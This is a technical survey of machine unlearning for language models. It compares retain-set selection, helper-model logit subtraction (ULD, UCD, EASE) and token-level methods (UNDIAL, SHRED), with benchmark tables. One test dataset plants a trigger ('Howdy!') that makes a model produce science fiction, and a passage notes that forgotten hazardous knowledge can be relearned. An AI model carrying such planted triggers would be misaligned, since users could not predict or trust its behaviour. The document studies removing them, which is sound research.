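MMLU can detect a general collapse. When Ling and colleagues removed the retain loss from RA², accuracy fell to 26.8%, close to guessing. The retain set was therefore needed to prevent such a collapse, and a small sample of ordinary text was apparently enough to do so.

MMLU is much less sensitive to losses of particular knowledge. Reducing the number of anchors from 5,000 to 512 lowered accuracy after a WMDP example from 41.8% to 37.0% but left ordinary MMLU accuracy almost unchanged. The gap was wider on SUITE. After GradDiff with the narrow retain set, Llama lost more than half its accuracy on new questions from tiers 1 to 5, yet its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.0% to 56.8%. In the Ministral run, MMLU accuracy rose slightly while accuracy on the most distant tiers fell by a third.

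A model unlearned with 25 examples could therefore have lost many specific facts that it would have kept with 500. To find out, Ling and colleagues would have needed the forget score for each subset and questions like SUITE's, which have known answers and cover several distances from the forgotten subject. Their result does show that the amount of generic text in a retain set is a poor measure of how well the set protects other knowledge.

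### Choosing examples by their gradients

To build SUITE's tiers, someone must decide which subjects are close to the forgotten one. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead presents an automatic search of the training data. It addresses the case where a developer has only one unwanted output from the model and must find both the forget set and the retain set.

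The RASLIK method computes the gradient of the loss on the unwanted output and on every training example. Examples whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the unwanted output's go into the forget set. The "antipodal" examples, whose gradients point most nearly in the opposite direction, go into the retain set. Full gradients have billions of entries, so RASLIK multiplies each one by a few random lists of +1 and −1 and keeps only the results as a short summary. These summaries approximately preserve the angles between gradients. Reversing the sign of the unwanted output's summary turns the search for forget data into a search for retain data with no extra computation.

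The formula for a single training step gives a reason to doubt this choice. If a retain example's gradient is opposite to the forget gradient, training on it moves the parameters in the same direction as gradient ascent on the forget set. This helps the model forget, but it also further damages any knowledge that overlaps with the forget set.

Liu and colleagues tested RASLIK on two models, two versions of gradient ascent with a retain loss, and two datasets. In one dataset, the word "Howdy!" at the start of a prompt triggers science fiction, and in the other the model must forget facts about a virtual world. To isolate the retain set's effect, they also ran a version with RASLIK's forget set and randomly chosen retain examples. Compared with the random examples, RASLIK's retain set improved both forgetting and retention in four of the eight comparisons. In the remaining four, it improved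 one but worsened the other.

RASLIK's retain set helped most clearly with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on the science-fiction task. Retention, measured by overlap with reference answers, rose from 0.511 to 0.555, and the average probability that an answer was not science fiction rose from 0.466 to 0.911. On the virtual-world facts, the same model, trained with the same unlearning method, forgot more with RASLIK's retain set, but retention fell from 0.299 to 0.272. Better retrieval can evidently help, though random retain examples were often competitive.

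Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, object that examples unlike the forget set are not necessarily useful for preserving other knowledge. Their method first removes the part of each retain candidate's gradient g that lies along the forget gradient g_f:

g′ = g − (⟨g, g_f⟩ / ‖g_f‖²)·g_f

GRACE then sorts the candidates into clusters by what remains and picks a few examples from each whose combined gradients approximate the cluster's average. Picking from every cluster prevents a common type of text from filling the retain set. In tests with two subjects, two model families and four unlearning methods, GRACE preserved more general ability than RASLIK in most settings and removed the targeted knowledge about as well. GRACE also chooses the forget set differently, so some of the gain may come from that rather than from the retain data.

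*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* compared retain examples close to the forget set with examples typical of the retain data as a whole. The typical examples could preserve general ability, but they did less to separate the forgotten facts from similar facts the model should keep. Selecting examples by both criteria gave intermediate results.

### Using the retain set to weight the forget set

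A developer can also use the same retain data differently. Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, weaken the push on forget examples that seem most likely to harm retained knowledge. They average the gradients of all retain examples, then give each forget example i a score a_i, the dot product of its gradient with that average. Its weight in the forget loss is

w_i = n · exp(−a_i/τ) / sum of exp(−a_j/τ) over all forget examples

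where n is the number of forget examples. The weights average 1. If three examples score 0, 0.01 and 0.02 and τ is 0.03, the setting Niu and colleagues used, their weights are about 1.35, 0.96 and 0.69.

Niu and colleagues prove that, for a single small step of gradient ascent, this weighting lowers the retain loss by about ησ²/(τ − κ) compared with equal weights, where η is the step size and κ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores. If every forget example overlaps equally with the retain data, σ² is zero and all the weights are 1, so the method has no effect.

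Niu and colleagues tested GUARD by making Llama-2-7B forget 20 TOFU authors. Before unlearning, the model's answers about the other authors scored 98.6 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones. The score fell to 78.5 after NPO, but only to 89.3 after NPO with GUARD, which also forgot slightly more about the 20 authors. With gradient ascent, GUARD raised the score from 0.2 to 22.4, so most of the loss remained.

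Niu and colleagues calculated the points lost on other knowledge for every 100 points of forgetting. For the retained authors, the loss was 31.7 points with NPO, 14.3 with GUARD, and 17.8 when GUARD calculated its weights from only a fifth of the retain set. The weights depend on an average, which changes little with fewer examples as long as they are representative.

GUARD also reduced the loss of knowledge about real authors from 23.4 to 13.6 and about general world facts from 5.9 to 2.7, although TOFU's retain set covers neither. It can therefore partly protect knowledge outside the retain set if that knowledge has a gradient similar to the retain set's average. But a single average cannot represent everything a model knows. A fact whose gradient has little in common with the average does not affect GUARD's weights, even if it overlaps heavily with the forget set.

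### Where the forgotten subject ends

In principle, a retain set could contain all the pretraining data except the forget set (Bushipaka et al., 2025, *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*), but that is far too much data to list or train on. SUITE needed more than 400 retain questions for only 25 facts. Language models wrote the questions, and people checked the choice of topics. SUITE's researchers acknowledge that it may still have gaps.

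More examples also require more decisions about what the model should forget. The forget set of the earlier benchmark behind LKF* includes a question about which NASA centre runs the shuttle programme, but SUITE's researchers think the model should keep that knowledge. Such disagreements affect the outcome because training extends the refusal to whatever the retain examples do not rule out. With LKF*, the refusal spread to the whole history of the shuttle, although the forget set covered only the disaster. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* concludes that the retain set "defines the effective forget set".

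Adding retain examples right up to the edge of the forgotten subject risks undoing the unlearning. Li and colleagues found that retain text close to hazardous subjects could teach the model the unwanted knowledge again. The SUITE researchers saw a similar effect when they trained unlearned models further on the retain questions alone. Even with JensUn++, which resisted this best, 11% to 23% of the forgotten facts became recoverable, depending on the model, although none of those facts was the answer to a retain question.

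## Can a helper model learn the unwanted knowledge so that it can be subtracted?

Developers can usually list what a model should forget, even when they cannot list everything it should keep. Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD), a 2024 method by Ji and colleagues, relies on this. It trains a small assistant model to learn the forget set and as little else as possible, then subtracts the assistant's logits from the main model's. The main model's weights never change, so only the subtraction can harm its other knowledge.

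### How the subtraction works

As they generate an answer, both models read the text so far and give every possible next token a logit. ULD combines the two sets of logits:

l_new = l − α·l_a

Here l stands for the main model's logits, l_a for the assistant's, and α for the strength of the subtraction.

Suppose there are only three possible next tokens and α is 1. The main model's logits are (5, 2, 1), which give the first token a probability of 0.94.

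| Query | Assistant's logits | New logits | Probability of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the forgotten subject | (4, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 1) | 0.21 |
| Unrelated, flat assistant | (0, 0, 0) | (5, 2, 1) | 0.94 |
| Unrelated, leaking assistant | (1, 0, 0) | (4, 2, 1) | 0.84 |

A flat assistant gives all tokens the same score. Whether that score is 0 or 3 doesn't matter, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. In the last row, the assistant gives the right answer a slightly higher score on a question where it should be flat, so the subtraction lowers that answer's probability.

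A leak of this size would not change the output of a model that always picks the most likely token, as Ji and colleagues' models did. It matters more when a model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If the probability of each token in a ten-token answer fell from 0.94 to 0.84, the probability of the whole answer would fall from 0.52 to 0.18.

Ji and colleagues train the assistant by reversing the usual objective:

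minimise L_f(φ) + β·L_u(φ)

where φ stands for the assistant's trainable parameters. L_f is the ordinary cross-entropy on the forget set, which the assistant now learns instead of unlearning. L_u is the cross-entropy on retain text against a uniform distribution, in which all tokens are equally likely. Neither loss can fall without limit, so the training has no runaway term like the one in gradient ascent.

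The assistant consists of the first eight of the main model's 32 layers, followed by the main model's output layer. These weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only LoRA adapters with fewer than 20 million parameters. Reusing part of the main model also gives both models the same vocabulary, which is necessary for subtracting their logits token by token. On TOFU, an epoch of ULD took less than a third as long as an epoch of NPO.

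### Why missing retain data should matter less

The usual objective requires the main model to keep its knowledge, and the model can lose whatever the retain set leaves out. With ULD, the assistant only has to lack that knowledge. If the assistant never learned when Geoffrey Hinton was born, there is nothing about his birth to subtract from the main model's answer, whether or not the retain set mentions him. In the Newton experiment described earlier, ULD still gave Hinton's birth details correctly after ten epochs.

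However, an assistant that has not learned Hinton's birth date may still give higher scores to months and numbers after "born on". Subtracting those scores would make the main model less likely to produce dates in general. The retain loss is meant to remove such differences in score, so ULD still depends on its retain set. The set's task is easier, though, because it has to teach the assistant to score every token equally on ordinary text, instead of preserving a different answer for each fact. Whether the assistant also does this on text outside the retain set would have to be tested.

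*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* proves a limit on the effect of a small departure from flatness. The ideal correction turns the original model's probabilities into the retrained model's. If a method's correction differs from the ideal by at most ε for every candidate answer, apart from a shift common to all of them, each answer's probability is within a factor of e^(2ε) of the retrained model's, which is 1.22 for ε = 0.1. For a question that the forget set never affected, the ideal correction is flat, so the bound limits the damage from a leak.

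### Results in 2024

Ji and colleagues tested ULD by trying to remove knowledge of 20 TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference on the forget set. By convention, a value above 0.05 means that the test detects no significant difference between the two. ROUGE-L measures how much a model's answers overlap with the reference answers, here for the authors whose information it should retain.

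| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE-L on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | about 0 | 0.62 | 98.2 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 18.6 |
| NPO with KL | 0.07 | 0.32 | 22.9 |
| NPO with cross-entropy | 0.29 | 0.53 | 41.1 |
| Offset unlearning (NPO with KL) | 0.00004 | 0.48 | 34.8 |
| ULD | 0.48 | 0.62 | 85.9 |

ULD left model utility unchanged, but ROUGE-L on the retained authors still fell by 12 points. The score dropped further as the model forgot more authors, from 98.3 after 2 to 93.4 after 10 and 85.9 after 20. In the last case, the retain set had only 400 of the 3,600 question-answer pairs about other authors.

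The loss on retain data outside that set of 400 kept rising under NPO but stayed stable under ULD. This is the most direct support for Ji and colleagues' argument, although a stable average loss evidently did not preserve every answer.

In the Harry Potter task, average accuracy on six standard tests was 66.93% before ULD and 66.85% after, compared with 61.8% for the best version of NPO. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.81 to 9.95 with ULD and to 14.85 with that version of NPO. The retain set covered hardly any of the knowledge behind these scores. But the six tests have little to do with novels or magic, so subtracting the output of an assistant model trained on a Harry Potter book is unlikely to affect them. The results do not show whether ULD preserved knowledge of similar books.

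Offset unlearning, developed at about the same time, also uses an assistant's logits. It adds the change in the assistant's log-probabilities since the start of training to the main model's log-probabilities, and trains this combined output with the usual forget and retain losses. In Ji and colleagues' tests it did much worse than ULD, with an accuracy of at most 58.7% in the Harry Potter task. They had to write their own version of it, so the comparison may understate its performance. Still, the result suggests that an assistant does not help much unless its training objective changes too.

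### What keeps the assistant flat

ULD's results depended on extra training data. For each TOFU question-answer pair in the forget set, GPT-3.5 wrote two paraphrases and two wrong answers. The paraphrases joined the assistant's forget set. The wrong answers joined its retain set, where training pushes the assistant towards equal scores. Ji and colleagues then left out one or both kinds of extra data:

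| Paraphrases | Wrong answers | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE-L on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10⁻⁷ | 0.53 | 34.1 |
| No | Yes | 10⁻⁹ | 0.63 | 84.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.51 | 0.55 | 72.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.52 | 0.62 | 86.4 |

Without either, ULD preserved the answers about retained authors even less well than NPO with a cross-entropy retain loss, which scored 41.1. The assistant had never learned about those authors, but its predictions on questions about them were not flat. Ji and colleagues explain that without the wrong answers, the assistant tends to give a forgotten author's answer to any question of a similar form. Subtracting the assistant can therefore damage knowledge it never learned, and the 400 retain examples alone did not prevent this.

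The remedy did not require more retain data, because GPT-3.5 wrote the wrong answers from the forget set alone. This is encouraging for developers with incomplete retain sets. Such answers are easy to write for short questions about invented people, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that suitable extra data may be hard to create for other material. They used no wrong answers in the Harry Potter task.

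The paraphrases had the larger effect on forgetting. Subtraction removes only what the assistant has learned, so an assistant that has learned only one wording of a fact may leave the others in place. ULD therefore depends less on the retain set and more on the forget set, which has to cover the unwanted knowledge in all its forms. Full coverage is easier to achieve for 400 planted question-answer pairs than for everything a model has learned about virology. Giving the same extra data to gradient ascent and NPO with KL made both worse, so the data alone does not explain ULD's advantage.

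### A second test of ULD

In *Temper-Then-Tilt*, Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026) reran ULD on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. They tuned every method mainly for forget quality and averaged the results of five runs. The table gives their results for forgetting 20 TOFU authors, with ROUGE-L on a scale from 0 to 1. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that does not compare the model with the original.

| Method | Forget quality | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts |
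|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.000 | 0.995 | 0.949 | 0.905 |
| NPO | 0.185 | 0.542 | 0.416 | 0.664 |
| SimNPO | 0.536 | 0.745 | 0.890 | 0.904 |
| ULD | 0.012 | 0.978 | 0.952 | 0.904 |
| Temper-Then-Tilt | 0.671 | 0.992 | 0.856 | 0.863 |

ULD preserved almost all the knowledge of real authors and world facts that the retain data did not cover, whereas NPO lost more than half its score on real authors. But ULD's forget quality was only 0.012, which means the test easily distinguished the model from the retrained one. Forget quality was 0.169 when there were ten authors to forget. Part of ULD's good retention may come from incomplete forgetting, because a weak subtraction removes little knowledge of any kind. If this version of ULD was trained without paraphrases, that would explain the weak forgetting, given Ji and colleagues' ablation.

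The method that Block and colleagues propose replaces the assistant with a classifier. For each possible next token, the classifier estimates the probability f that the resulting text belongs to the retain data and not to the forget data. The new distribution is

p_new ∝ p^(1/T) · f

The temperature T is at least 1, and raising it flattens the original distribution p. In the three-token example, the first token is 20 times as likely as the second, but only 4.5 times as likely with T = 2, so the classifier has less to correct. Block and colleagues prove that, without this flattening, even a small classifier error can leave much of the forget set in place if the model has memorised it very confidently.

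The flattening also affects every other question. With T = 2, the first token's probability falls from 0.94 to 0.74 even if the classifier changes nothing. In the experiment, the average probability of correct answers about retained authors fell from 0.99 to 0.42, although the answers themselves hardly changed. Answers about real authors, however, got worse by nine points.

Block and colleagues also prove a bound on the damage to retained text when T is 1:

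KL(p_retain ‖ p_new) ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

Here p_retain is the distribution of all the data to be kept, γ is the forget set's share of the data, and δ is how much the classifier's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. A good classifier has a small δ, which makes the bound look reassuring, but δ is an average over all the data, both to be kept and to be forgotten. A developer whose retain set is unrepresentative can measure the classifier's error only on the kinds of text that set covers, and the error may be much larger on other text.

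### Subtracting the difference between two helpers

A single assistant has to be flat on everything it should not subtract. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, avoid this requirement by training two helpers from the same small base model, one on the forget set and one on the retain set. Their method, Unlearning via Contrastive Decoding, subtracts only the difference between the two:

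log P_new = log P − α·(log A_forget − log A_retain)

Anything the two helpers' outputs have in common cancels out. In the three-token example, if both helpers give (1, 0, 0) on an unrelated query, the difference is zero and the first token keeps its probability of 0.94, even though neither helper's output is flat. Knowledge outside both training sets should be fairly safe, because both helpers inherit it from the same base model and differ on it only where one of the fine-tunings has changed it.

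The formula would give exactly the retrained reference if the helpers were as large as the main model, one trained on all of its data and the other on all of it except the forget set, and α were 1. Suriyakumar and colleagues show that smaller helpers also suffice if the difference between them is always the same multiple m of the difference between the two large models, and α is 1/m. They do not expect this proportionality to hold exactly.

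They made Llama-2-13B forget the news articles in MUSE, using two 7-billion-parameter helpers and the best of four values of α.

| Method | Knowledge to forget | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 38.1 | 46.2 |
| UCD | 36.4 | 43.9 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 28.8 | 34.3 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 0.0 |

UCD scored close to the retrained model on both measures, while NPO removed more than retraining would have and lost a quarter of the knowledge it was meant to keep. But the second column tests only the retain set's own subject matter, so the table gives little evidence about knowledge that set doesn't cover.

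UCD's main limitation is that it needs a base model that was never trained on the forget set. This requirement was easy to meet for news published after Llama 2's training data ended. Suriyakumar and colleagues could not find such a model for the Harry Potter books, so they left that part of MUSE out. A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge that a model learned in pretraining would face the same difficulty.

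### How much to subtract

All these methods have a strength setting that their designers chose by trial. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, criticise ULD, UCD and Temper-Then-Tilt for this and propose a way to calculate the setting. They write the methods in one form:

log q = log p + η·(log r − log d) − a constant

Here p is the original model's distribution and q is the corrected one. The helper distribution d imitates a model trained on all the data, and r imitates one trained without the forget set. In UCD, d and r are the two helpers. In ULD, d is the assistant, r is the uniform distribution and η is α.

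Let p* be the ideal distribution after removing the forget data. Dine and Furon prove that, on average over inputs,

KL(p* ‖ q) = KL(p* ‖ p) + Z(η) + η·[KL(p* ‖ r) − KL(p* ‖ d)]

Z(η) is the average of log Σ p·(r/d)^η, where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when η is zero. In the useful case, it first falls below zero, then rises and crosses zero again at a value called η_max, which a simple search can find. If η is no larger than η_max and r imitates p* at least as well as d does, the correction cannot take the model further from the ideal on average. For the forgotten-subject query alone in the three-token example, η_max is about 0.75. At that strength, the first token's probability would be 0.42, whereas α = 1 lowered it to 0.21.

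The second condition can be used to check ULD for leaks. For ULD, it requires a uniform guess to imitate the retrained model better than the assistant does. If the assistant favours the right answers to retained questions, it beats a uniform guess on those questions, which suggests the condition isn't met. Dine and Furon test the condition on retained examples that the helpers have not seen, and set η to zero if d predicts them better than r does. The equivalent test for ULD would check whether the assistant predicts ordinary text better than chance.

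However, the check uses held-out examples from the retain set, so it cannot detect a leak on subjects the retain set does not cover. The guarantee is also an average, so q can be closer to the ideal overall and still lose particular facts.

Dine and Furon ran their experiments on image classifiers. In one experiment, they used helpers whose training they had deliberately cut short to make a classifier forget pictures of aeroplanes. Fixing η at 1 reduced the divergence from the retrained model on test images from 0.52 to 0.26, and using η_max reduced it to 0.04. When the helpers were accurate, η = 1 did as well as η_max. Calculating η therefore seems most useful when the helpers are poor, but nobody has yet shown this for language models.

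### Adding nearby knowledge back

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* objects that a single assistant can subtract retained knowledge that resembles the forget set. Its method, EASE (Evidence Attribution and Subtraction Estimator), uses a deletion assistant and a compensation assistant:

l_new = l − b₁·l_del + b₂·l_comp

The researchers use sentence embeddings to find the retain examples closest to the forget set. For 20 TOFU authors, they pick 80 examples out of 400. The deletion assistant learns the forget set and these near examples, and gives equal scores on the rest. The compensation assistant learns only the near examples, and gives equal scores on the forget set and the rest.

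In the three-token example with b₁ = b₂ = 1, both assistants might give (3, 0, 0) on a question about nearby retained knowledge. The two corrections then cancel, and the first token's probability stays at 0.94. On a forgotten question, the deletion assistant gives (4, 0, 0) and a perfect compensation assistant gives all three tokens equal logits, so the probability drops to 0.21. If the compensation assistant instead gives (1, 0, 0), the probability only drops to 0.42. The compensation assistant can therefore protect nearby knowledge, but it can also restore some of what the deletion assistant removes.

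The table compares EASE with ULD on the task of forgetting 20 authors. ROUGE-L again measures answers about the authors to be kept.

| Model | ROUGE-L before | ULD: forget quality | ULD: ROUGE-L | EASE: forget quality | EASE: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.2 | 0.48 | 85.9 | 0.65 | 80.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.2 | 0.43 | 73.6 | 0.58 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.1 | 0.37 | 61.2 | 0.97 | 56.7 |

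EASE forgot better than ULD on all three models but kept less of the retained authors' answers. The pattern was the same with ten authors to forget. On Llama-2-7B, for instance, ROUGE-L on the retained authors' answers was 79.2 with EASE and 93.4 with ULD. EASE has higher model utility than ULD in all of these comparisons, but that score also includes probabilities and other subjects. The case for compensation is therefore weaker than it appears from the summary scores. The Llama-2-7B figures for ULD match those of Ji and colleagues after rounding, so they may not come from a new run.

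EASE did better than ULD on 232 questions that mix a forgotten author with a retained one. Overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.315 with ULD and 0.245 with EASE, compared with 0.282 for the retrained reference. Overlap with the retained answers was 0.249 with ULD and 0.259 with EASE, a difference too small to mean much.

Choosing near examples was critical. With 40 near examples and ten authors to forget, ROUGE-L on the retained authors was 79.2. It fell to 4.1 with 40 random examples and to 3.3 with the most distant ones. The researchers kept all other settings fixed, and different strengths might have limited the drop. But a developer whose retain set lacks close neighbours could do far worse with EASE than with ULD, which needs no such selection.

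The paper also reports that EASE needs only one-ninth as many retain examples as its competitors, including ULD (400 instead of 3,600). But Ji and colleagues list only 400 original retain examples for ULD on the same task, so EASE does not appear to need less retain data than ULD.

### Costs at every query, and what stays in the weights

Fine-tuning adds no computation once it is finished, whereas a helper model has to run alongside the main model for every token. ULD's eight extra layers add about a quarter to the layer computation of a 32-layer model. Ji and colleagues point out that running the two models in parallel can avoid much of the delay, but it doesn't reduce the computation. UCD's two 7-billion-parameter helpers slightly more than double the number of parameters in use with a 13-billion-parameter model, but add only a fifth with a 70-billion-parameter model.

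Subtraction leaves the original model's weights unchanged, so they still hold the unwanted knowledge. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and releases only the corrected output, users never see the original logits. But if the developer releases the weights, anyone can skip the subtraction and use the original model. Input gates have the same weakness because they also leave the weights unchanged.

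The helper model adds a risk because it is trained specifically on the unwanted knowledge. To remove hazardous biology, a developer would have to build and store a small model that specializes in it. Fulfilling a request to erase personal data would require making another copy of the data in a second set of weights.

Dine and Furon offer distillation as an optional last step. The developer trains the main model to reproduce the corrected output, so that it no longer needs the helpers. On image classifiers, this was stable and slightly improved the results. In a language model, distillation would again change weights that all of the model's knowledge shares, and the corrected output could guide that change only on the training texts.

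## Can the forget data alone be used to protect everything else?

Assistant models still need some retain text to teach them to give equal scores on ordinary language. But a forget document is mostly ordinary language. Xu and colleagues give the example "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*." Only the last word contains the fact to remove, while the rest is grammar and vocabulary that the model needs for many other sentences. A method could target that word and train the model to keep its predictions for the other words unchanged, so that the forget set also served as retain data.

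FLAT, another retain-free method, described in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025), pairs each unwanted answer with a harmless template, such as a refusal, and trains the model to favour the template. Gradient rectification, which the next section covers, also has a retain-free variant.

### Lowering the memorised token

In *UNDIAL* (2024), Dong, Lin and colleagues start from the original model's logits at each position of the forget text and lower one of them:

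l_target = l − γ·e_x

Here e_x is 1 for the memorised token and 0 for every other token, and γ sets the strength. The method turns these logits into probabilities and trains the model to match them. The target comes from the original model and never changes, so training has an end point, which gradient ascent lacks.

Subtracting γ from a token's logit divides its odds by e^γ. If the memorised token has a probability of 0.6 and two others have 0.3 and 0.1, subtracting γ = 3 from the memorised token's logit changes the probabilities to about 0.07, 0.70 and 0.23. The other two tokens stay in a ratio of three to one.

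UNDIAL subtracts γ from the memorised token's logit at every position, even where that token is an ordinary word. If the model gives "was" a probability of 99% after an author's name, setting γ = 10 lowers the target probability to below 0.5%, so the model learns to avoid the natural word there.

Dong and colleagues tested UNDIAL on GPT-Neo 125M, a small model, using passages it had memorised from its training data. Extraction likelihood measures how much of a passage the model still reproduces. MAUVE compares the model's writing on other subjects with human text, and higher scores are better. Perplexity here is measured on the model's own writing.

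| Method | Extraction likelihood | MAUVE | Perplexity | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.202 | 0.718 | 17.2 | 50.3% |
| NPO, weaker setting | 0.114 | 0.685 | 26.5 | 51.5% |
| NPO, stronger setting | 0.038 | 0.026 | 17.7 | 42.1% |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 32.6 | 50.0% |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 65.6 | 49.9% |

UNDIAL avoided the collapse that occurred with NPO at its stronger setting. But with γ = 10, UNDIAL still damaged the model's writing, as MAUVE fell by more than a third and perplexity nearly quadrupled. Average accuracy on the six question-answering tests fell by less than half a point, so those tests alone would not have revealed the damage.

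FUNDIAL, a variant of UNDIAL, uses a grammar program to find nouns and names, and lowers the memorised token's probability only at those words. It balanced forgetting and writing quality better than UNDIAL did. FUNDIAL leaves all other words out of the loss, so its training does nothing to preserve the model's predictions for them.

### SHRED's four stages

Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, add that missing part. Their method lowers the memorised token only where the model found it least probable, and trains the model to match its original predictions everywhere else. It has four stages:

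1. **Record the original predictions.** A frozen copy of the model reads the forget text and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. SHRED skips the question or the opening of the document, where probabilities are low only because the model has little context.
2. **Choose where to forget.** SHRED ranks the remaining positions by that probability and picks the lowest fraction P, by default half of them.
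3. **Build the targets.** At the chosen positions, SHRED sets the memorised token's probability to zero and scales up the others to fill the gap. At the remaining positions, the target is the original prediction. To save memory, SHRED keeps only the most likely tokens in each target.
4. **Train.** The model learns to match all the targets through a single KL loss.

Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.30, 0.97 and 0.60, and P is 40%. SHRED picks the third and fifth positions. If the original distribution at the fifth is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with the memorised token first, the target is (0, 0.75, 0.25). SHRED trains the model to keep its original distributions at the other three positions.

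The example shows an error in the published loss, which compares the two models only on the tokens left after the removal. On the last two tokens alone, the untrained model's probabilities are already 0.75 and 0.25, so the loss would start at zero and nothing would change. SHRED can forget something only if the comparison includes the memorised token.

A second version of stage 3 also removes the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. In the example, these are the first two tokens, so the target becomes (0, 0, 1). This blocks paraphrases of the fact but forces the model towards a continuation to which it originally gave a low probability.

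### Does low probability identify the unwanted words?

Hu and colleagues argue that pretraining makes common phrases probable and leaves names, dates and unusual events relatively improbable, even after a model has memorised the text. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) provide an indirect check in *Learning What to Forget*. They ranked the tokens in TOFU answers using several rules, then compared the rankings with labels showing which tokens carry the unwanted facts. Each rule's score is the percentage chance that it ranks an unwanted token above an ordinary one, so guessing scores 50.

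A rule that ranks the most probable tokens first scored 33. The reverse order, which SHRED uses, would score about 67, roughly the same as picking nouns. SHRED's rule is better than chance, but it would still put about one pair in three in the wrong order.

Yüce and colleagues' own method, ATWU, scored 75. It learns to give a token more weight if the model can forget it without raising the retain loss. This requires a retain set, and a word that matters only in text outside that set could look safe to forget.

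Picking the right tokens did not guarantee good unlearning. Yüce and colleagues scored each method by subtracting the percentage of retained knowledge it lost from the percentage of unwanted knowledge it forgot. Even with perfect token labels, gradient ascent scored 39.5, while a bounded loss with the same labels scored 86.2. FUNDIAL and ATWU performed almost equally when the test used the original wording, but when it included paraphrases, FUNDIAL had removed 41% of the unwanted knowledge and ATWU 84%. Both used a retain loss in these tests.

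### Results beside the original model

Hu and colleagues compared SHRED with the original model and, where one existed, the retrained reference. Hubble is a set of models that researchers pretrained from scratch with planted passages, some about people and some from books. The utility score is MMLU accuracy for Hubble, a combined measure of five general abilities for RWKU, and knowledge of other news articles or books for MUSE.

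| Benchmark | Forget-set memory: original → SHRED | Retrained | Utility: original → SHRED | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-News | 0.584 → 0.202 | 0.208 | 0.552 → 0.389 | 0.550 |
| MUSE-Books | 0.594 → 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.669 → 0.519 | 0.745 |
| RWKU | 80.1 → 27.7 | none | 63.5 → 56.5 | none |
| Hubble, people | 1.000 → 0.113 | 0.119 | 0.501 → 0.512 | 0.515 |
| Hubble, books | 0.197 → 0.176 | 0.169 | 0.501 → 0.505 | 0.515 |

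SHRED removed about as much of the targeted knowledge as retraining would have, which is a strong result. However, the paper's claim that it preserves utility does not hold on three of these five tests. The model lost 30% of its retained-knowledge score on MUSE-News, 22% on MUSE-Books and 11% of its utility on RWKU. Retraining would have barely lowered the score on MUSE-News, and the retrained model scored higher than the original on MUSE-Books.

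The results support the weaker claim that SHRED can compete with methods that use retain data. On MUSE-Books, it retained slightly more knowledge than SimNPO with a retain loss, which scored 0.512. On RWKU, CEU, a baseline that also used a retain loss, beat SHRED on both forgetting and utility, with scores of 26.5 and 58.2. But CEU collapsed completely on MUSE-Books, so SHRED was more consistent across the two benchmarks.

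On TOFU, SHRED lowered the average probability of the forgotten answers to 0.055 and left model utility at 0.637, about the same as the original model's 0.63. A breakdown of the TOFU results, which puts SHRED's utility at 0.66, shows that this stability hides a loss:

| Questions | Probability of correct answer: original → SHRED | ROUGE-L: original → SHRED |
|---|---|---|
| Retained invented authors | 0.99 → 0.74 | 0.98 → 0.79 |
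| Real authors | 0.07 → 0.25 | 0.91 → 0.92 |
| World facts | 0.02 → 0.11 | 0.90 → 0.86 |

Knowledge of the retained authors fell by about a fifth to a quarter, but the summary score rose because it is a harmonic mean, which gives low scores the most weight. The harmonic mean of 0.99 and 0.07 is 0.13, and the harmonic mean of 0.74 and 0.25 is 0.37.

Hu and colleagues think that fine-tuning on invented authors had crowded out real-world knowledge and that SHRED restored some of it. For example, after SHRED the model correctly answered that Khushwant Singh wrote *Train to Pakistan*, which both the original and the retrained model got wrong. But answers about real authors barely improved overall, and answers about world facts got slightly worse, so most of the gain was in the model's confidence. A model that learned everything in pretraining would have no such fine-tuning to undo.

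SHRED was at least stable. On TOFU, utility stayed within 0.02 of its plateau over tens of thousands of extra training steps. When the researchers unlearned 2, 10 and 20 authors in succession, utility fell by 0.08 with SHRED and by about 0.15 with NPO and RMU.

### How could ordinary words protect unrelated facts?

A retain text protects a fact only to the extent that their gradients overlap, as the formula for a single training step showed. To predict "was" after one author's name, the model uses grammar and perhaps the general form of a biography, but it doesn't need to recall where another author was born. If unlearning weakens the model's memory of that birthplace but not its grammar, the loss on the ordinary words doesn't rise. Those words can therefore help keep the model fluent, but they offer little direct protection for facts the document never mentions.

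SHRED may also limit the loss of such facts by attacking fewer tokens. Hu and colleagues varied P from 10% to 100% on TOFU and found the best balance with P between 50% and 75%. At 100%, where SHRED is essentially UNDIAL, it did worse. But lowering P means both attacking fewer tokens and protecting more, so this comparison cannot separate the two effects. FUNDIAL improved on UNDIAL without protecting any tokens, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from attacking fewer tokens.

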